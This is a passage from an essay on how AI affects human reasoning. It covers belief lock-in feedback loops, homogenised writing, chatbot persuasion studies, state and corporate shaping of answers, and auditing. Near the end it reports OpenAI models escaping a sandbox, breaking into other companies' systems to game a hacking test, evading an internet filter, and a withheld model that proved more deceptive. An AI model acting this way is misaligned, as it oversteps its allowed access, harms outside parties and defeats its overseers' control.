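Qiu and colleagues call the threshold condition relatively weak, because in a group of 100 users a trust of just over a tenth is enough to meet it. The condition would be weaker still with a billion users if the AI's trust in each user stayed the same, but that isn't plausible. If training averages users, so that each has a weight of 1/(N − 1), the multiplier is λ₂, and the loop amplifies beliefs only when people trust the AI more than their own evidence, as some people probably do on some subjects. The paper doesn't measure either kind of trust in real systems.

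Qiu and colleagues also name factors that work against entrenchment, including fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people. For example, a model can learn mathematics from a proof checker instead of from what its users already believe.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues tested the loop in ordinary language with 100 agents, each simulated by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was simulated by the same model and based its view on the agents' opinions. Another model then placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

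The theory predicts the move towards agreement. The move to the extremes is harder to interpret, because the agents were told that the authority had expertise, forbidden to call the issue complex, and required to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words. The agents also never saw any new evidence, which a locked-in belief is supposed to resist.

Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people change their beliefs less than models do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with agents built to match each of them and found that the agents simulated the people's belief updates poorly. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that agents reading a social media feed became more alike in their wording, but that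 minority views declined only with some models.

### What people typed to ChatGPT

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to record. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and arranged these in a tree with general subjects near the root and specific ones at the tips. To measure diversity, they drew pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that held both. If *T* is the size of the tree and *B* the size of that branch, then:

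diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

The score is 1 if the concepts have nothing in common and 0 if they are all the same. The main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

On that measure, diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both groups. The time trends alone therefore give the hypothesis mixed support.

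If a new version of the model has learned from recent users, its release should strengthen the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues could test three updates, and the diversity trend turned downward after each. Other measures of diversity broadly agreed for two of the updates and gave mixed results for the third. The researchers then followed the heaviest 1 percent of users to check whether individuals had changed, and not just the mix of people on the site. All six versions of that analysis pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The result on the main measure, with 181 users, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

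These results fit the hypothesis but give it little support. An update changes many things about a model at once, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks what people talk about rather than what they believe, so a thousand people who all ask about abortion would score as very uniform even if they disagreed completely. The data don't show whether anyone's beliefs were false or hard to change. According to the abstract of a workshop version of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, falling diversity in ChatGPT data prompted the hypothesis. If that was the same data, Qiu and colleagues were partly testing the hypothesis against the pattern that had suggested it.

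Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, later compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and concluded that WildChat contains far too many expert users and automated requests to represent ordinary use. Among Copilot users, the user population as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, mostly because newcomers differed from earlier users. A trend across a whole collection of conversations can therefore appear when hardly anyone has changed. This turnover matters less for the analysis that followed the same people over time, but that analysis had the weakest results.

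*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined how WildChat users phrase their requests. Each user settled into habits within a few conversations, but these habits didn't strongly converge across users. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied. This shows that a new model can lead people to try new phrasings again, but it doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues, because phrasing isn't opinion and moving to a different model isn't the same as an update.

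A randomised experiment would be far more informative. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users and not others. An AI company could run the same experiment on a much larger scale, with records of the same users over years.

### Fast updates and a single AI

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, studies the same loop with a different model and finds that it matters how quickly the AI updates. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their belief with the AI's answer and the beliefs of the people they listen to. The AI updates by mixing its previous answer with a weighted average of people's current beliefs. Everyone always ends up agreeing, and the paper examines how far this consensus is from the plain average of everyone's original evidence, which is the best estimate anyone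 could make.

Even without AI, the consensus can give a majority too much weight if people listen mostly to their own group. In one example, a majority is twice as large as a minority, and links are five times as likely within a group as between groups. Based on its size, the majority should get 67 percent of the weight in the final belief, but the equations give it 76 percent. The second case includes an AI whose training gives the majority its fair 67 percent. A slow version of this AI keeps 90 percent of its previous answer in each round, and a fast version keeps 10 percent.

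| Weight that people give the AI's answer | Majority's weight with a slow AI | Majority's weight with a fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 50% | 68% | 70% |
| Majority 1%, minority 90% | 74% | 81% |

When both groups use the AI equally, either version brings the consensus closer to the ideal. When the minority depends on the AI and the majority mostly ignores it, the fast version leaves the consensus further from the ideal than it would be with no AI. This happens because the AI keeps picking up beliefs that the majority has already shaped and passes them on to the minority as if they were new information.

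A designer who knew exactly who listened to whom could correct for this in training, but nobody does. The main theorem is therefore about training weights that would help in every plausible community. A range of such weights exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but effectively none exist if it updates too fast.

Updating slowly helps because the AI still largely reflects what people thought before they began to influence one another. This has no drawback in the model, where no new evidence arrives after the start and old answers never go out of date. But a medical chatbot that updated as slowly as possible would recommend implants that surgeons had stopped using. The practical lesson is probably to keep a record of evidence that people gathered independently and give it extra weight in training, which a developer could do while updating as often as it liked.

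Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones, each trained on people with firsthand knowledge of a particular topic. In their model, local AIs always improve learning compared with having no AI, and replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. This follows almost directly from the model's definitions, because the global AI has to use the same training weights for every topic. It can't give nurses more weight on hospital wards and dockworkers more weight on ports. A real language model can weight sources differently for different questions, and if it did that well, it would behave much like a set of local AIs. The result is therefore a better argument against treating all users' opinions alike than against large models.

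### More alike in writing than in thinking

Beliefs can also become uniform simply because everyone asks the same system and gets the same answer. Uniformity is fine when the answer is right, but everyone also shares the system's mistakes. If eleven doctors judge a case independently and each is wrong a tenth of the time, the majority will be wrong in about one case in 3,400. If all eleven repeat the answer of an AI that is wrong a tenth of the time, the majority will be wrong in one case in ten.

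The evidence that AI has a homogenizing effect is strongest for writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found style becoming less varied on Reddit, in scientific papers and in college application essays. AI-written application essays also resembled those of well-off applicants. In a 2023 experiment, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model tuned using human feedback. Only the tuned model made the essays more alike.

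Using AI often helps individuals come up with ideas but makes the group's ideas less varied. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a whole more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another in which people brainstorming with ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different people's ideas overlapped more because ChatGPT had suggested similar things to all of them. That paper also notes that most earlier studies compared text written by AI alone with text written by people alone, which is poor evidence about people who write with AI.

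Some results suggest that AI does not always make a group's ideas less varied. In a large online experiment published in 2025, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people ideas from AI alongside those of earlier participants. Heavy exposure to the AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, but no better. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which group members revised one another's stories. Groups of AIs lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance of variety and creativity.

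The instructions people give an AI also make a large difference to the variety of its ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counted the distinct combinations in 830 ideas from each source. People produced 196, and a language model with no special instructions produced 85. The same model produced 152 when told to reason step by step, and 240 when it also played a different ordinary person each time. Few users will bother with such instructions, so most will get the less varied default output.

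There is less evidence that AI is making people's opinions and reasoning more alike. Sourati and colleagues cite several studies in which models tended to express mainstream, Western views and failed to reflect the range of opinion within a group, even when told to speak for it. These studies tested models, so they don't show that users' opinions are converging. Sourati and colleagues also worry that step-by-step reasoning will crowd out intuitive and associative thinking, which is a reasonable guess with little evidence so far.

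If models are the source of the sameness, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) suggests that developers will find it difficult to train away. The researchers taught a model deliberately strange metaphors, including "Time is a sandwich", and then asked it for a metaphor about time. In 48 percent of its answers, time was a river. The model learned a natural metaphor after one example but needed five to seven to learn the sandwich one. They conclude that models acquire their preferred answers in pretraining, the first and largest stage, when a model learns to predict text, and that later training mostly reveals and strengthens those preferences.

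### Camps with an AI each

The opposite fear is that people will divide into groups that each trust a different AI. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a short piece that Gooen labels speculative fiction, describes such a future. By 2028, Trump's supporters use a reasoning system called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle use DR-INTELLECT. Managers use punchier products from consulting firms. DR-BAYSIAN is the most accurate system, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and hardly anyone outside hedge funds and a few technical academics cares about its accuracy.

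People then bet through their AIs. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its lead shrinks. All the systems come to agree on precise questions about the near future, because being wrong there is expensive. On other questions, the losing systems develop worldviews in which the bets don't count, or which nobody can test. The camps compete for undecided people, who are easier to win over than committed opponents. Eventually almost everyone with resources is locked in to one system and hands more and more decisions to it.

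The scenario depends on four premises. People must choose an AI because it suits them, and its good record on questions with clear answers must not lead them to trust it on other questions. An AI that defends a false worldview must be able to keep up with one that attacks it. The systems must also do roughly what their users want, since Gooen assumes that humanity broadly solves AI alignment. The first premise is easy to believe, given how chatbots flatter their users. The third is the most doubtful, and Gooen lists the size of the advantage honest systems would have as an open question.

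Most people now use one of a few general systems, which looks more like uniformity than like Gooen's camps. But these systems can still answer each user differently. *MemBubble* (2026) measures how an AI's memory of its user narrows the range of its answers to open-ended questions. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalising a model merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

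Their equations suggest that small chambers are less dangerous at the same level of trust. If the 100 people with a mutual trust of 0.11 split into two camps of 50, each with its own AI, the multiplier falls from 1.21 to about 0.6, and both camps find the truth. Each camp would get stuck only if its mutual trust were above 0.14. But members may well trust an AI that shares their politics that much more.

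### Bets, rival models and experiments

Bets would push the camps to reconsider their beliefs where questions have clear answers and the loser can't avoid the loss. A hospital that follows a bad AI on knee surgery has to pay for the repeat operations, whatever its managers think of the evidence. But a voter who follows a bad AI on trade policy is barely affected by his own mistake, and will never see how the other policy would have worked out. Gooen's scenario is consistent with this, since its camps agree about next month's facts and disagree about everything else. Bets might therefore leave people with excellent short-term predictions but no common view of what to do.

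Putting the same question to a rival AI helps only if that AI has different evidence. Suppose the 100 people with a mutual trust of 0.09 start using a second AI that learns from the same 100 people, and trust it as much as the first. The multiplier doubles from 0.81 to 1.62, and a community that was heading for the truth gets stuck. If they divide their trust between the two AIs instead, the multiplier stays at 0.81.

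Fortier and colleagues chose their test questions from a set on which different models are known to give similar answers, although *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence for this similarity. In Gooen's scenario, rival camps use AIs that disagree with each other, but one of these AIs, DR-MAGA, has become very good at making its users distrust another, DR-BAYSIAN.

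Experiments provide evidence that no AI got from its users. For an experiment to change minds in both camps, the camps would have to agree beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result, so that neither side's AI could explain the result away afterwards. They would also need someone they both trusted to run it. This is feasible for a trial of a knee implant, but much harder for a question such as whether a society has become less fair, because the camps may not even agree on what to measure.

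## Deliberate influence through AI systems

A company that owns a chatbot could spread a belief deliberately, whereas a feedback loop can spread one without anyone intending it. If the company wanted the man with the worn-out knee to have surgery, it could add a sentence to the chatbot's hidden instructions, and he would have no way of knowing. Experiments on persuasion give a rough idea of how much this might change his opinion and how soon the effect would fade.

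### Debate champions, canvassers and AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with unusually persuasive people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

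The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best could win up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
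| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row comes from a later experiment in which 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

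The AI's advantage seems to lie in how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

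In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, although the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. All these conversations were by text between strangers, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

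*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Knowing a lot about the user may add little persuasive power, since Argyle et al. (2025) found that messages tailored to the individual were hardly more persuasive than a single generic one.

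### Eight weeks of hints

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to sit through an argument. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for their own tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

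The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The range for the covert effect on the vote ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so there may have been no effect.

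Both results can be true because users seldom saw the covert argument, and it was weak when they did. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen, 40 percent of the users they were trying to influence never saw basic income mentioned. Adjusting for people who never received the intended argument doubles the covert effect, to 0.068. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect was about 0.14, perhaps because it had less time to fade. The remaining gap between 0.14 and the open conversation's 0.36 probably reflects the weaker message. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. This breakdown of the tenfold gap is rough because people with recent openings were not a random group.

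A company could push harder than this, but its users might notice. Users in the study noticed even these hints a little, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and saying they were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects, but they think even a small effect could matter in a close election.

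The result is more reassuring about voting than about medical decisions such as knee surgery. People rarely ask chatbots about basic income, so a company that wants to promote it has to slip it into conversations about other subjects. The man with the bad knee brings up surgery himself and wants a recommendation, so a biased answer would look like the help he asked for.

### How quickly persuasion fades

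Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months. When a chatbot praised social media in a side test by Velez and colleagues, about three fifths of the shift remained after three weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. Before the 2024 US election, Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot for about six minutes moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the same research, says that roughly one third of the shift lasted a month.

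Hackenburg and colleagues, who had the longest follow-up, found that after five to ten months the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Roughly 15 percent of the AI's effect on opinions remained, whereas only about 1 percent would have remained after five months if it had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month. The studies covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

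One odd exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which found a larger shift in moral judgments after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. The study had only about 50 participants, so the increase may well be due to chance.

Doubt may be easier to produce than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The AI reduced their confidence for up to 21 days but never increased it. This effect would be more useful to a government that wants citizens to distrust a damaging report than to one that wants them to love its leader.

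A single conversation therefore mostly passes the recovery test, because opinions drift back when the persuasion stops. But the owner of a chatbot that people use every day can keep persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and found no clear build-up, though most users had seen the argument only a few times or not at all.

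### Where a company or a state can shape the answers

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and they or a government can influence its answers at each stage, starting with the text it learns from. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media in a widely available collection of training text. They then trained an open model, Llama 2, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

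Commercial models show a similar slant. In 75 percent of comparisons, human judges rated answers to questions asked in Chinese as kinder to China's institutions and leaders than answers to the same questions in English, without knowing which answer was which. Across 37 countries, models favoured the government more in the languages of countries with less press freedom, though this is only a correlation. These governments presumably wrote their propaganda for people, but now that they know models are trained on it too, they have a reason to write more.

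Developers next adjust the model using feedback on its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery was unintended, but a company could deliberately give a model a political slant by choosing which answers to reward.

Filtering happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 model about sensitive issues in China through the company's own service, some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A filter like this is at least easy to spot, because the user can see that an answer is missing.

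China's government regulates several of these stages. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content such as calls to overturn the socialist system, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register before release, and 611 services had registered by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

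Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other five at most 3 percent. The Chinese model that refused least was released before China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

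The study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, since a generally cautious model might also refuse often. But the gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by changing only the country in a request. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional.

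### Grok's instructions in 2025

The quickest way to change a chatbot's answers is to change its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users usually can't see. The best-documented examples involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt by someone who had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter checks and said it would start publishing its prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

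Two months later, xAI itself told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, Czopek reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). xAI added the instruction over a weekend and removed it the following Tuesday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

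Musk also intervened over individual answers. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Shifting Grok's political answers as a whole proved harder. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under its successive prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData (2025). So a prompt can change a particular answer overnight, but it is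 an imprecise way to give a model a consistent ideology.

An AI system can also reflect its owner's views without being instructed to. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI admitted that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this.

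### Published rules and who can change them

Some developers publish long documents on how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, forbids a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions and discourages it from volunteering opinions on them. It allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. One test it gives for manipulation is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone.

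Google's much shorter public guidelines for its Gemini app call for several points of view on political subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. In July 2025, xAI's published prompts told Grok to consult sources representing all sides of a controversy and to treat the media's viewpoints as biased. The Decoder notes that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, which could matter more than the prompts.

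All four companies favour political balance in their published rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic also spell out what would count as manipulation, which gives users and journalists a standard to hold them to. However, each company writes its own document and can change it without asking anyone outside. A published rule also doesn't show what instructions a model is running on today. When xAI explained the July posts, it quoted a sentence from Grok's prompt that Willison could not find in the published history. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that several parties can change a system prompt at any time, and that users may mistake the effects for the model's own character.

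### Can anyone check a few providers?

Because most people use one of a few AI systems, the handful of people who control them could influence an unusually large number of beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues describe how this could happen without a secret plan. If both sides in an election campaign use the same AI to persuade voters, its supplier can tilt the result by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) adds that governments that adopt these models also import the developers' values.

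Competition should limit this power if users notice that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them, since they can then leave. In the eight-week experiment, users who received the covert arguments said they were less inclined to keep using the chatbot, but they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The commercial penalty was therefore small, but the arguments also had little influence on users.

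Rival chatbots may also draw on the same biased source. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Its account of an Ohio abortion law introduces the governor as a longstanding "pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia simply reports that he signed the bill. Someone who has never used Grok could encounter that wording in another company's chatbot.

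Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer better protection against sudden changes, because the developer can't alter a downloaded copy and whoever runs it can write the prompt. But the copy keeps any slant from training. R1's political restrictions persist across languages and pass to other models trained on its outputs, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Retraining can remove some of them. In 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity knew what to look for because refusals are obvious, but a slight preference for one kind of knee operation would be much harder to find and remove.

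So far, people don't seem to discount what a machine tells them. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-written made it no less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. Suspicion of political bias may have more effect, as Velez and colleagues cite research showing that AI persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. But this distrust is useful only if it is directed at chatbots that are actually biased, and ordinary users are badly placed to tell which ones are.

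Outside testers are better placed to detect this influence, but testing only for truthfulness is not enough. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, asks 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. It can catch a model that repeats a myth, but not a chatbot that tells a patient only true things about surgery and never mentions that physiotherapy might work as well.

Testers can look for that kind of slant by asking the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to do this from the answers alone. Its test cases included a copy of Grok 4's real prompt that the researchers had altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method also works on long, realistic prompts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by several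 models, mostly every two weeks, from July to September 2025. That schedule could easily have missed Grok's July instruction, which lasted only a few days.

Testers also have to pose as different kinds of people, because a system may change its answers to suit the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok was the only system tested whose answers about guns shifted to match the user's stated identity on abortion. The audit also found large changes between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but did not establish whether xAI had intended them.

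Velez and colleagues are right that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so a good enough test could find it. But those answers now depend on who is asking and what the chatbot has stored about them. Tests with invented users can reproduce only some of this variation. A much better test would, with users' consent, sample real conversations, which only the AI companies have.

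## Which companies and governments can make the decisive choices

Outside testers can show that a chatbot is slanted, but they can't make its owner fix it. Only a few organisations have the power to make the most important choices about AI.

A decisive choice is one that only a few actors can make and that determines for a long time which options remain. A company makes one when it publishes the weights of a powerful model, because it can never get all the copies back. A person who picks a chatbot does not, since they can switch the next day. Many choices fall between these two. Small choices can also add up to a decisive one, as when every hospital in a region stops teaching trainees to find adenomas without software.

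Five kinds of choice matter most for human reasoning:

- training a stronger model or delaying it, which affects how much of people's thinking AI can take over
- releasing a model, and deciding how it answers by default
- adopting it in government, the armed forces and other large organisations, which then arrange their work around it
- passing laws that companies have to obey
- agreeing limits between states, without which each can point to the other as a reason to hurry

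### Why Finnveden looks to companies and governments

Lukas Finnveden's *What's important in AI for epistemics* gives two reasons for concentrating on frontier AI companies and governments. The first is that, when AI becomes able to do almost any economically useful task, these organisations will probably have the best models and methods before anyone else. This would give them a head start in using AI to find out what is true.

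The decisions of companies and governments also carry weight. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over but many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to judge the danger reasonably, he would cut his estimate of the risk by more than half. He therefore wants to show companies and governments early how useful AI advice could be, so that they invest in it before they face their hardest decisions.

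AI companies can use their most powerful models before the public can. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Governments are less likely to have early access because they mostly depend on private suppliers. Few countries apart from the United States and China have a leading developer on their territory that they could give orders to. A health minister in Portugal, for example, gets the same model as everyone else, on the same day or later.

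The head start is also short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A few months could matter enormously if AI were speeding up AI research at the time. Otherwise, most governments could do little in that time.

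A company with the best model won't necessarily use it to reason better. Finnveden can imagine companies that work steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis and share the results, but also companies that use their AI almost entirely for technical research. He adds that being able to imagine both may only reflect his own ignorance.

His claim about the weight of decisions is convincing for a takeover, where a few people decide how fast to go and what precautions to take. It is weaker for the loss of reasoning skill. The tutoring trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee suggest that a lot depends on teachers, whom no AI company controls. Companies and the governments that can give them orders have the most influence over what AI can do and how it behaves by default, but schools, hospitals and employers have more say over whether people keep practising.

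Finnveden wants the best AI advice to spread beyond a few organisations. He thinks it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that they can check one another. He also argues for settling on methods early, because people will more readily back a truth-seeking method while they still expect it to support their views. Once a party learns that AI forecasters predict its budget will fail, for example, it has a motive to oppose AI forecasting.

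### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off system meant to contain it. It broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, to score higher on a test of its hacking skills. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

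In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing frontier training work and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the breach and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

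OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second such pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the internet blocked (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*).

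OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

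OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company's central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Nobody outside a company can stop a model that quickly. But OpenAI also set its own conditions for resuming in September and judged whether it had met them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. That would be an improvement, though a company that writes and approves its own documents can also make exceptions for itself.

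OpenAI's leaders answer to a safety committee that can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power when they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

None of the 2026 pauses was meant to protect human reasoning. OpenAI paused over concerns about hacking, containment and models that deceive. The closest it has come to protecting users' reasoning was in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered them. The pauses show that a company can stop, but not that it would stop because its users were forgetting how to weigh evidence. That kind of decline triggers no warning and may even increase sales.

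### What one company's delay achieves

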